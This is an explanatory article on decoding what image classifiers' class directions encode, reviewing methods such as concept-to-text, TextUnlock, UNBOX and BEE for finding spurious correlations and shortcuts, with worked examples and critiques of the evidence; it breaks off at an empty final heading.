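# Decoding what a classifier's class direction encodes to find spurious correlations

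## What is a class direction, and how does a background get into it?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class, such as "dumbbell" or "hummingbird", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that store a vector, or list of numbers, for each class, called the class direction. The network turns the picture into a vector of the same length and picks the class whose direction matches it best. The network learns class directions from labelled pictures, so they can encode anything that helped to tell those pictures apart, including things that merely tend to be near the object. Concept decoding translates a vector such as a class direction back into words or recognisable features, so that a person can see what it encodes.

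Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka's *Inceptionism* (2015), a post on Google's research blog, gives an early example. They started from random noise and gradually changed it to raise a trained network's score for one class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as in a natural photograph. For "dumbbell", this produced dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. They guessed that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

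That explanation was a guess based on one picture. Two years later, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested it numerically in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts from an image search engine and measured how the dumbbell score responded to each concept. Arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. The test could not detect the influence of concepts they did not think to try, and any method that needs a person to list the concepts has the same limit.

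### The last layer and its directions

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, takes an image x and computes its representation h(x), a list of numbers. The last layer then gives each class k a score:

score of class k = w_k · h(x) + c_k

Here w_k is the class direction and c_k is the bias, a constant added to class k's score for every image. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) examines a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, whose representation has 2,048 entries. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so the last layer of such a network is a table of 1,000 directions with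 2,048 numbers in each.

This simple step can recognise a hummingbird because the encoder has already turned the image into a representation that a linear classifier can easily use. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe producing such a representation as the network's task, and training directly pushes the last layer to do so. They measured the effect with probes, which are separate linear classifiers fitted to a network's internal numbers without changing the network. On a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. A probe after the last block of layers got 31% wrong, and the error fell almost steadily in between.

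A probe can test for any property, such as whether the picture contains water. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains that information, but the last layer may not use it. Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish between what the representation contains and what the last layer uses.

Kim and colleagues used the same tool to give a concept a direction. To find one for "striped", they pass pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets of representations. The vector perpendicular to the boundary is the concept direction, v. Calling v the direction for stripes implies that stripier images have representations further along v, whatever else the images show. Moving a representation a small step ε along v changes the score of class k by ε(w_k · v), where w_k is the class direction. If w_k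 · v is positive, stripes raise the score; if it is zero, they don't affect it. Kim and colleagues warn that a randomly chosen set of images also yields a vector, so obtaining v doesn't show that it represents the concept.

### Sentences as directions

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, produces directions from text instead of from collected examples. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, raising the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each image and its own text and lowering it for all the wrong pairings. Both encoders end in a linear map into a shared image–text space, which makes the vectors for a photograph and a sentence directly comparable.

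CLIP classifies an image by encoding a sentence such as "A photo of a dumbbell" for each class and picking the sentence whose vector is nearest to the image's. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier with no bias term, whose weights come from the text encoder. A class direction in CLIP can therefore be the vector of a sentence. On ImageNet, such directions reached 76.2% accuracy, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training photographs. This is decent evidence that sentence vectors point in visually meaningful directions, which is why the same space can also be used to find the words nearest to a direction learned from labelled images.

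A sentence's vector differs from a learned class direction. On most of the datasets Radford and colleagues tried, the sentence classifier scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier fitted to labelled images in the same space. The fitted directions must encode useful information about the dataset that the class name does not supply, which could be finer detail of the object or scenery.

### A two-feature example

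Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, the two classes are equally common, and the representation has two entries, o and b. Entry o measures features of the bird, such as its beak, feet and plumage. Within each class it follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, so the classes overlap. Entry b is the background, +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the bird in 95% of images. Within each class, o and b are independent.

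The best prediction adds up the evidence from the two entries, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of how many times likelier one class is than the other). For the bird, the ratio of the two bell curves gives ((o + 1)² − (o − 1)²)/2, which is 2o. For the background, water is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times likelier behind a waterbird than behind a landbird, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Together:

log-odds of "waterbird" = 2o + 2.94b

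A linear last layer can compute exactly this, for example with class directions (1, 1.47) and (−1, −1.47), because only the difference between them affects the prediction. A typical waterbird (o = 1) standing on land scores 2 − 2.94 = −0.94, so the classifier labels it a landbird. It classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if o is above 1.47, which is true of only about 32% of them.

The table compares this rule with one that uses the bird alone.

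| Rule | Background matches | Background does not match | Average, 95% matching | Average, 50% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2o + 2.94b | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| 2o | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

In the first row, the rule that uses the background is the best possible one for these data, beating the bird-only rule by 12 points on average. A training procedure that minimises average error should find this rule when it is working correctly.

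The weight on the background is ln(p/(1 − p)), so it depends only on the match rate p. It is zero at 50%, 1.10 at 75%, and 2 at about 88%, where a land background exactly cancels the contribution of a typical waterbird. How the pictures were gathered therefore determines how much "water" the waterbird direction contains. The clarity of the bird matters too. If the variance of o falls to a quarter, the weight on o rises from 2 to 8, and the typical waterbird on land scores 5.06, well above zero. Similarly, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that models tend to pick up the accompanying feature when the relevant feature is noisier. It adds that training also tends to favour whatever is easier to learn, which the example leaves out.

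In a real representation, none of the 2,048 entries comes with a label, and bird and water may share entries, which is one reason weights can mislead. The last layer can also use only what the encoder supplies. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data and finds damage throughout the network. Early layers mostly add the accompanying feature, and late layers mostly lose the relevant one. In the example, skewed data may make o noisier as well as increasing the weight on b. The noise would reduce the weight on o, so both effects would show in the class direction.

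### Correlation, shortcut, harmful shortcut

A spurious correlation is a fact about data, while a shortcut is a fact about a model. It helps to keep the two terms apart, though people in this field often use them for the same thing.

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a class and a feature that does not define the class. *Navigating Shortcuts* traces such links to two origins. Some exist in the world, such as the link between waterbirds and water, where they spend more of their time. Others come from the sampling, as when only the waterbird photographs have a photographer's signature. Which features are spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the beak would be spurious.

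*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead emphasizes that spurious correlations involve nonessential features, and that they are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Some papers go further and call the features "non-predictive", which is hard to take literally because, in the example above, the background alone predicts the class 95% of the time and the bird alone only 84%. *Navigating Shortcuts* seems right to say that the definition should not depend on the correlation's strength, since even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

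A shortcut is a spurious correlation that the trained classifier relies on. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A test set drawn from the same pool as the training set could not have exposed this. Networks trained on photographs make similar mistakes. Classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one network labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd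 of grazing sheep".

The empty hillside is the more alarming of the two failures, and Neuhaus and colleagues would call the hillside a harmful spurious feature. They call a feature spurious if the classifier has already picked it up as a shortcut, and harmful if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. In their example, a classifier may recognise hummingbirds well and still treat a feeder as weak evidence for the class, much as people use context to become surer of what they see. The shortcut is harmful if a feeder with no bird gets the label "hummingbird". It may not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test set, where a feeder usually comes with a hummingbird. It can also override an object that is present, as when networks labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

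The two-feature rule is harmful in this sense. When o is 0, meaning there is no bird, the rule gives an empty lake a 95% probability of being a waterbird. But it has only two classes to choose from, so this is weaker evidence than a classifier choosing a bird class over 999 others for an image of a feeder with no bird.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) builds a benchmark around the same definition of harm. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, produced about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of landscape, and a captioning model helped remove pictures with no dog. In half of the tasks, each breed has its own usual landscape, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one training set and 87% in another, and the test shows each breed in a different landscape. In the other half, two breeds share two landscapes, the other two breeds share two more, and the test swaps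 the landscapes between the two pairs of breeds. All the training methods tested scored 98–99% on pictures with the same pairings as in training. When the pairings changed, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored between 53% and 84%, depending on the task. Its mistakes suggest that it relied on the landscape. In one task, most of the dachshunds in the training pictures were on mountains, and the network misclassified bulldogs on mountains as dachshunds.

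Spawrious does not fully test the definition, because every picture in it contains a dog. The benchmark shows that a background can override an object, but not that a background can trigger a class on its own. Testing that would require pictures of mountains without dogs.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Much of the work on shortcuts reports results on two older datasets, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses both.

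The Waterbirds dataset is close to an image version of the two-feature example. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

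CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, used here to train classifiers to tell blond hair from dark. Hair color is correlated with gender in this dataset, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Gender is part of the person and was already in the original photographs, so a method that works well on Waterbirds may not work on CelebA.

Each dataset has two classes and two values of the accompanying attribute, which makes four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups. In the two-feature example it is 31.8%, against an average of 96.0%. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 with standard training, which scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The Waterbirds average weights the groups by their share of the training set, so it reflects accuracy when backgrounds usually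 match the class.

The networks failed even though they had enough information about the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to minimise the loss of the worst group, and regularised it strongly, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 91.4% and average accuracy fell slightly to 93.5%. The ordinary network had also classified nearly all of its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which a two-number rule could not do. A large network can memorise the exceptions in its training set and then get new ones wrong.

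Worst-group accuracy also varies a lot with training details. With the ordinary objective, the same type of network scored 60.0% on the worst Waterbirds group after training to convergence, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in all three cases.

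## How can a class direction be turned into words, and what do the words show?

To measure worst-group accuracy, someone must guess which feature accompanies the class and label the test images for it. This is manageable for two kinds of bird on two backgrounds, but much harder for ImageNet's thousand classes. Decoding a class direction into free text could suggest the feature without a list of candidates written in advance. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei et al., 2023) introduces such a decoder, called concept-to-text. For the class "water tower", it produced the word "freeway" from one of the three classifiers tested.

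### From a class direction to one word

The entries of a ResNet-50's class direction have no meaning outside that network, so a language model cannot use them directly. CLIP's vectors can be compared with sentences, and concept-to-text therefore starts by translating the classifier's space into CLIP's. The researchers run ImageNet's training photographs through both encoders, which gives two vectors for each photograph x: h(x) from the classifier and g(x) from CLIP. They then find the matrix A and the offset vector b that minimise

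average over x of ‖A h(x) + b − g(x)‖²

This is ordinary least-squares regression, done once for each entry of the CLIP vector, and it needs no labels. Moayeri and colleagues kept the map this simple because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the vectors it transforms.

The translation is decent but loses information. For many pairs of networks, a map of this kind accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the target network's entries. Once their representations were translated into CLIP's space, networks trained without labels sorted photographs into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy by comparing them with sentences. Most networks did barely better than chance at recognising digits.

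The class direction needs rescaling before it goes through the map, because the researchers fitted the map to image representations, and a class direction's entries may be much smaller or larger. Scale matters because the map adds an offset b. If the class directions w are tiny, A w is close to zero and the output is close to b for every class, so all 1,000 classes would decode to much the same word. Moayeri and colleagues multiply all the class directions by a single constant, chosen so that the variance of their entries equals that of the image representations. They report a drastic improvement, especially for transformers, a family of networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

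The last step turns the translated vector into text with ZeroCap, an image-captioning method that combines CLIP with GPT-2, a small language model. *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) describes the procedure as adapted for its own decoder. GPT-2 generates likely next words, a text encoder turns each resulting sentence into a vector, and the method compares these vectors with the target. It then adjusts extra inputs to GPT-2, leaving the model's weights fixed, so that better-matching words become more probable, and selects the most probable word. In concept-to-text, the sentence starts with "Image of a" and the method adds only one word, because GPT-2 tends to add false details when it continues. Decoding all 1,000 classes of a network takes minutes.

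### How people judged the words

Moayeri and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. A worker saw a collage of photographs from one class and the decoded word, and was asked whether the word described the main object. There were four possible answers:

- yes
- somewhat, because it describes a similar object
- no, but it describes another object common in the images
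- no, it is unrelated to the images

Two workers judged each word. The words came from three ImageNet classifiers: a ResNet-50, a Swin transformer, and a transformer trained with Dino, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Each percentage below includes the one in the column before it.

| Classifier | Main object | Main or similar object | Any relevant object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 69.5% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
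| ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 88.4% | 95.1% |
| Dino | 60.5% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| Average | 67.1% | 83.1% | 93.9% |

So the decoder usually finds the object or something close to it. The difference between the last two columns, which averages 10.8 points, is more relevant to finding shortcuts. It comes from answers in which a worker said the word described some other object common in the pictures. Moayeri and colleagues interpret these words as spurious features and give "freeway" as their example. The difference is 6.8 points for the ResNet-50 and 15.7 for Dino.

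The 10.8% is the share of individual answers that were "another common object", and the two workers often disagreed. If "main object" and "similar object" count as one answer, the pairs agreed 75.3% of the time. Merging "another common object" with them, which leaves only related and unrelated, raises agreement to 88.9%. The 13.6-point difference is the share of words for which one worker chose "another common object" and the other chose the main or a similar object. At 10.8% per worker, two workers give 21.6 "another common object" answers per hundred words, and 13.6 of those come from these split pairs. Only 8 answers remain, so both workers chose "another common object" for at most 4 words in a hundred.

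Agreement about which words were unrelated to their class was even weaker. Workers answered "unrelated" about 6% of the time, and two people who gave that answer at random 6% of the time would agree on 88.6% of words, almost the same as the observed 88.9%. The paper describes agreement as generally high, but it compares this figure with a chance rate of 25%, which is too low because even two people answering by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. The study is good evidence that most words suit their class, but it does little to show which of the remaining words are scenery and which are noise.

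### Freeways, bedrooms and Pluto

The paper lists the decoded words for 45 randomly selected classes. Some of the more telling ones are:

| Class | Swin | ResNet-50 | Dino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | monastery | monastery | monastery |
| Boa constrictor | python | python | python |
| Water tower | large | tower | freeway |
| Mosquito net | young | bedroom | bedroom |
| Bridegroom | wedding | wedding | flower |
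| Gas pump | vending | garage | garage |
| American alligator | lizard | lizard | Florida |
| Front curtain | small | Pluto | world |
| Maltese (a dog) | replica | puppy | Pluto |
| T-shirt | member | shirt | comet |

"Bedroom", "wedding" and "garage" are plausible scene features, and two classifiers produced each of them. "Freeway" is less reliable because only Dino produced it. Dino's class direction may encode roads more strongly than the others do, but noise could also produce a plausible word by chance.

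Some of the list is noise. "Pluto" doesn't fit the front curtain, though it might fit the Maltese through Disney's cartoon dog. Dino also gave "Saturn" for a product packet. Words about space keep turning up for unrelated classes, so they probably come from the decoder, perhaps because some translated vectors land where CLIP has no good match. Other outputs aren't whole words, such as "crocod" for the platypus, because GPT-2 writes in chunks of text that can be shorter than a word.

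### Where else "freeway" could come from

If many of ImageNet's water towers stood beside roads, the workers would accept "freeway" as a common object whether or not the classifier used the road, because they compared the word only with the photographs. Their answers can therefore show that a feature is correlated with a class, but not that the classifier relies on it as a shortcut. Testing for a shortcut requires changing the feature and measuring the score. Workers would also mark a correct word as unrelated if the classifier relied on something too subtle to notice in a collage.

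The regression can also add a background that the classifier never used. In the earlier example of waterbirds and landbirds, o measures the bird and b is the background. A classifier whose representation contains only o cannot detect water. CLIP's vector contains both o and b, so the regression has to predict b from o. It can do this fairly well because bird and background match in 95% of the images. The covariance of o and b is 0.9 and the variance of o is 2, so the slope is 0.45. The regression therefore maps a class direction that encodes only the bird to (1, 0.45) in CLIP's space, which includes a substantial water component.

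Fitting the map on images where bird and background match only half the time would bring that slope to zero. Moayeri and colleagues fitted theirs on ImageNet, the same data whose correlations the decoder is supposed to expose. A real network's representation probably contains plenty of information about roads and water, so the effect would be smaller than in this extreme case. The effect still seems a serious worry for a method whose most interesting outputs are objects that accompany the class.

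Treating a class direction like an image causes a further problem. A class direction affects the output only through its product with a representation, so a faithful translation should preserve those products. Suppose the background coordinate is three times as large in CLIP's space, so that the map turns (o, b) into (o, 3b). The map then turns the waterbird direction (1, 1.47) into (1, 4.41), which looks like mostly water. But the vector that gives the same scores in CLIP's space is (1, 0.49), which is mostly bird.

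Moayeri and colleagues suggest a variant that would preserve the scores, but leave it for future work. It would solve, without using any images, for a map that makes the classifier's class directions equivalent to CLIP's vectors for the class names. This would complicate the search for shortcuts, because each class direction would translate into its own class name by construction. Any scenery would have to show up in how the map treats images or other words.

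A single word can also leave out part of what a class direction encodes. The waterbird direction in the example contains both bird and water, and a one-word decoder can output only one of them. Similarly, the word "tower", decoded from the ResNet-50, doesn't rule out that the same direction also encodes a freeway. BEE, a later method, avoids this loss because it ranks named concepts by how strongly a class direction responds to them.

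CLIP and GPT-2 also add their own associations. All three classifiers went through the same decoder, and CLIP may place mosquito nets near bedrooms, so getting "bedroom" for two of the classifiers is weaker confirmation than it looks. A useful control would be to decode CLIP's average vector for photographs of mosquito nets. If that also gave "bedroom", the word would be weak evidence about the classifier itself.

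### Decoding without CLIP

The objection about CLIP motivated two later methods from an overlapping group of researchers. Sammani and Deligiannis reverse the translation by mapping text into the classifier's space. They train a small network on the 1,000 pairs of class name and class direction from an ImageNet classifier. For example, a text encoder with no training on images turns "an image of a tench" into a vector, and the network learns to predict the tench direction from that vector. Training takes about ten seconds. The network can then map any other phrase into the classifier's space, where one can compare it with an image's representation.

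A thousand examples is very few for learning this mapping, so the researchers tested it on class names it had not seen. They trained it on 900 classes and used it to predict directions for the other 100. With these directions, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 33% of the images from the unseen classes, with all 1,000 classes as options, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The mapping clearly captures something about the classifier's space, but two thirds of these images were still misclassified, so it could easily misplace a word like "freeway" too.

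Sammani and Deligiannis use this mapping and GPT-2 to generate a sentence for a single photograph. When they did this for a ResNet-50 and a photograph of a jellyfish, the sentence mentioned a glow. They looked through the training photographs, found that most of the jellyfish in them were glowing, and concluded that the network had learned a shortcut. As with "freeway", the photographs establish a correlation but not whether the network relies on it. The researchers also use CLIP again at the end, to choose the final sentence from the candidates.

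Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove CLIP from the translation and bring in the classifier's predictions. In the version published in 2026, Sammani and colleagues argue that explaining a classifier in CLIP's space amounts in practice to explaining CLIP. They also object that concept-to-text's map ignores the classifier's output probabilities. Their replacement, TextUnlock, trains a small network to move image representations into the space of a text encoder. For each image, it computes a similarity s_i between the moved representation and the sentence "an image of a ..." for class i. Training minimises

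L = −Σ o_i log(softmax(s)_i)

where o_i is the probability that the original classifier gave to class i. The loss is smallest when the new probabilities equal the old ones, mistakes included, and it uses no human labels. Moayeri and colleagues had mentioned training on the classifier's own predictions as an option for their map. Across 40 classifiers, TextUnlock lost about 0.2 points of accuracy on average. The ResNet-50 went from 76.1% to 75.8%.

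Matching the outputs this closely improves on a map trained without them, but two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. This concern is strongest where TextUnlock connects concepts to classes. Sammani and colleagues take a list of common English words and remove the class names and closely related words. They score each remaining word against the image, then weight the score by the word's similarity to the class name. That weight comes entirely from the text encoder, not from the classifier's class direction.

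This matters for their example of a dumbbell photograph whose top concept was "lift arm on the side". They present this as the known bias of associating dumbbells with arms, expressed in words. But a text encoder may well place "dumbbell" near phrases about lifting arms. Any photograph that TextUnlock moves close to the word "dumbbell" would then score highly for those phrases, even if the classifier had never associated dumbbells with arms. Comparing photographs of dumbbells with and without arms would help separate these explanations.

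The researchers' own list of failures shows that such leakage happens. The concepts for "drake", a duck, included "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates the word more with the musician than with the bird. A classifier could not have learned this from photographs of ducks. The researchers estimate that these wrong associations contribute only about 0.01% of the score, and say they are much rarer with a concept list written for ImageNet. These mistakes are easy to spot because they are absurd, but a plausible association from the text encoder, such as dumbbells with arms, would go unnoticed.

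Sammani and colleagues also tested whether changing the concepts changed the predictions. They collected 140 bird photographs from ImageNet's validation set, half waterbirds and half landbirds, and classified them through TextUnlock with the sentences "an image of a waterbird" and "an image of a landbird". The five classifiers they report had accuracies between 52.9% and 54.3%. Setting the bird concepts to zero reduced accuracy to between 41.4% and 44.3%. Keeping the bird concepts and shrinking all the others to a tenth instead raised accuracy to between 58.6% and 59.3%.

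Both changes go in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. Each classifier got just six to nine more of the 140 photographs right. The researchers take the low starting accuracy as a sign of background bias, but these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which lacks the artificial 95% pairing of the Waterbirds training set. Accuracy would also be near chance if the text encoder represented the unusual word "landbird" poorly. The test also changes concepts in the rebuilt classifier, so it doesn't directly show what the original would do if the water were removed.

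### Searching with generated pictures

All these methods need the classifier's internal numbers, which a company selling access to a model may not provide. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only output probabilities. It resembles the search that produced dumbbells with arms attached, but it changes a sentence instead of pixels. An image generator draws a picture from the sentence, and the classifier returns a probability for the class under study. A program turns the recent trend in that probability into written advice, such as making small adjustments or trying a different subject. One language model uses the advice to suggest edits, and another rewrites the sentence.

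The search runs for up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to the target class. During the search, UNBOX splits successful sentences into single words, generates a picture from each word alone, and keeps the five words whose pictures score highest. This addresses two weaknesses of concept-to-text. Each class gets several words, so "husky", "snow" and "sled" can all appear for dog sled, and each word is kept because a picture generated from it raised the classifier's output.

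Some of the results are good candidates for shortcuts. Pictures of water, waves or sea animals often triggered a ResNet-50's "snorkel" class. In a vision transformer, scenes of typing triggered "space bar", whether or not the key was visible, and classrooms triggered "library". These responses are better evidence of a harmful shortcut than a decoded word is.

However, UNBOX replaces CLIP's associations with the image generator's. For example, a picture generated from "husky" may well contain snow, and the classifier could be responding to the snow. A person can at least look for these associations, since they are visible in the pictures.

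Carnemolla and colleagues compared the five words for each of 30 ImageNet classes with the class name, using the similarity of their text vectors. UNBOX scored 0.64 for a ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer, against 0.03 for random words. CLIP-Dissect, which labels a network's internal units using CLIP and a set of images, scored 0.77 for the ResNet-50 and 0.27 for the transformer. This is an odd measure for finding shortcuts because it gives higher scores to words that name the object. A low score may mean that UNBOX correctly described a biased classifier, as the researchers acknowledge, but it may equally mean that the search failed.

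Their Waterbirds experiment is more informative. They started the search from "a picture of a bird" and used another model to describe the pictures that scored highly. The descriptions featured "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. They then used these descriptions to sort the training images into groups and retrained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for the same retraining with the true group labels, so the descriptions could stand in for human labels with little loss of accuracy. The search needed no training images, but the retraining did. Waterbirds also has one strong background cue, which the researchers knew about in advance.

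UNBOX is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search takes about four hours for one class and could take nearly six months for all of ImageNet. It also works poorly for cues that are hard to put into words. Many ImageNet photographs in the "howler monkey" class contain dense foliage with subtle textures, and the search for that class did not converge because changes to the sentence barely affected the score.

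## Can named concepts be ranked by how strongly a class direction responds to them?

Researchers can recover more of a class direction than one word captures by giving each concept in a list a vector and measuring how strongly the class direction responds to it. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this for networks that classify scenes, such as living rooms and crosswalks.

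They used 660 concepts, all of them objects or parts of objects, from photographs in which people had outlined and named each item. For each concept they fitted a probe that detects it at a given position in the image, and used the probe's rescaled weights as the concept direction q. They then wrote the class direction w as a sum:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + ... + sₙqₙ + r

The coefficients s must be positive, because "contains a sofa" is easier to understand than "contains the opposite of a sofa". The procedure adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever leaves the shortest remainder r. Multiplying both sides by an image's representation splits the class score into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

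Some of the contributions looked wrong. For example, VGG16, an older image network, correctly labelled a photograph "crosswalk", but "airplane" was among the concepts that contributed most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have been right for the wrong reasons. The concept detectors for VGG16 also had a mean average precision of only 0.69, where 1 is perfect, so the airplane direction may also respond to things other than airplanes, such as painted tarmac.

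The remainder is a bigger problem. It averaged 65.9% for a ResNet-50, so most of what the network used lay outside the 660 concepts. A longer list would help, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it might never bring the remainder to zero, because a network can use visual features that have no name.

### How BEE builds its list

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents BEE, called WASP in earlier versions of the paper, which gets a much longer list by taking phrases from image captions. BEE works in CLIP's shared image–text space, where any phrase already has a vector, so it avoids concept-to-text's regression, which could add a background. It keeps CLIP's encoders fixed and trains only a last layer on top, which means it trains a new classifier instead of decoding an existing one.

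Each class direction starts as the text vector of the class name. Training on labelled images then moves it towards whatever helps separate the classes, and stops when accuracy on the validation set no longer improves. Păduraru and colleagues rescale every direction to length 1 after each step.

A captioning model describes the training images, and a keyword extractor pulls short phrases out of the captions to serve as concepts. A filter then removes words related to any of the classes, using a language model and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. For ImageNet, the filter uses only WordNet. This leaves 294 phrases for Waterbirds and 368,170 for ImageNet.

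Writing t_c for the text vector of phrase c, its score for class k is

score(k, c) = w_k · t_c − min_j (w_j · t_c)

A phrase's score for a class is its similarity to that class's direction minus its lowest similarity to any class direction. The table gives an example with invented numbers for a classifier with three classes.

| Phrase | Similarity to "fire truck" | Similarity to "ambulance" | Similarity to "peafowl" | Score for "fire truck" |
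|---|---|---|---|---|
| road accident | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| firefighter | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| city street | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| traffic cone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| parade | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| close-up | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

"Close-up" has the third-highest similarity to "fire truck" but ranks last, because it is similar to every class and so does little to favour one over another.

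In the last step, BEE cuts the list where the scores fall furthest below a straight line drawn from the first score to the last. Here the line's values are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The largest gap is at the third phrase, which scores 0.12 against 0.20 on the line, so BEE keeps the first three phrases. On real lists, it smooths the scores before drawing the line.

The score also determines how much the log-odds change when an image's vector moves along the concept vector. The classifier multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax, so a small step ε along the "firefighter" vector changes the log-odds of "fire truck" against "peafowl" by 100ε × 0.28. In the earlier waterbird example, a concept vector (0, 1) for water would score 1.47 − (−1.47) = 2.94, which equals the background's weight in the log-odds.

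The formula does not require a phrase to be specific to one class. "Road accident" ranks above "firefighter" in the table even though it is almost as similar to the ambulance class as to the fire truck class. *BEE Aware of Spuriousness*, the web introduction by the research group bit-ml, gives a different formula, which subtracts the highest similarity to any other class. "Firefighter" would then score 0.18 and "road accident" 0.01. With two classes, the formulas agree on which phrases favour a class, but on ImageNet, where most classes have close neighbours, they could produce very different lists.

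The published list for "fire truck" starts with "firefighter spraying", at 0.34, and seven of its eleven phrases mention firefighters. The others include "flames painted" and "farmall parked" (Farmall is a make of tractor). BEE scores each phrase separately, so the list contains many near-duplicates. Zhou and colleagues' sum would avoid most of them, because once it includes one firefighter phrase, adding another would shorten the remainder very little.

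### Firemen, newspapers and shrimp

To test whether the phrases matter, Păduraru and colleagues trained a last layer on ImageNet and picked three phrases from its lists. They used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to draw an animal alone and the same kind of animal with the phrase added. Each case had 1,000 images, which they checked by hand to make sure the class suggested by the phrase was absent.

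| Animal | Added to the picture | Animal recognised, alone | Animal recognised, with addition | Suggested class | Labelled as suggested class, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100% | 5.3% | fire truck | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |

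Without the additions, the classifier never chose the suggested class. The peafowl result fits Neuhaus and colleagues' definition of a harmful shortcut, as when firemen are enough to trigger "fire truck" with no truck present.

The two dog cases are weaker. The classifier recognised fewer than half of the Mexican hairless dogs even when they were alone. It assigned 62.5% of the newspaper pictures to classes other than the dog and "crossword", and 52.2% of the shrimp pictures to classes other than the dog and the lobster. Some of those labels may have been reasonable. For example, ImageNet has a class for carbonara, which is a fair guess for a plate of pasta.

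Păduraru and colleagues also tested other ImageNet-trained networks on the peafowl and Bernese pictures. All ten networks in their main comparison recognised every peafowl when it was alone. With firemen added, accuracy ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, a network from the early 2010s, to 81.5% for a Swin transformer, with a ResNet-50 at 30.1%. Adding shrimp and pasta to the Bernese pictures lowered accuracy by 19.3 to 72.9 percentage points, depending on the network.

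The appendix covers about a hundred networks, and the results are more mixed. The firemen barely affected several recent networks, including an EfficientNetV2 that still recognised 98.3% of the peafowl. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe scored 80.1%, while one trained on the same labelled images with the older recipe scored 30.1%. Two networks recognised the Bernese mountain dog more often when it was next to shrimp.

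### Would any added object have done this?

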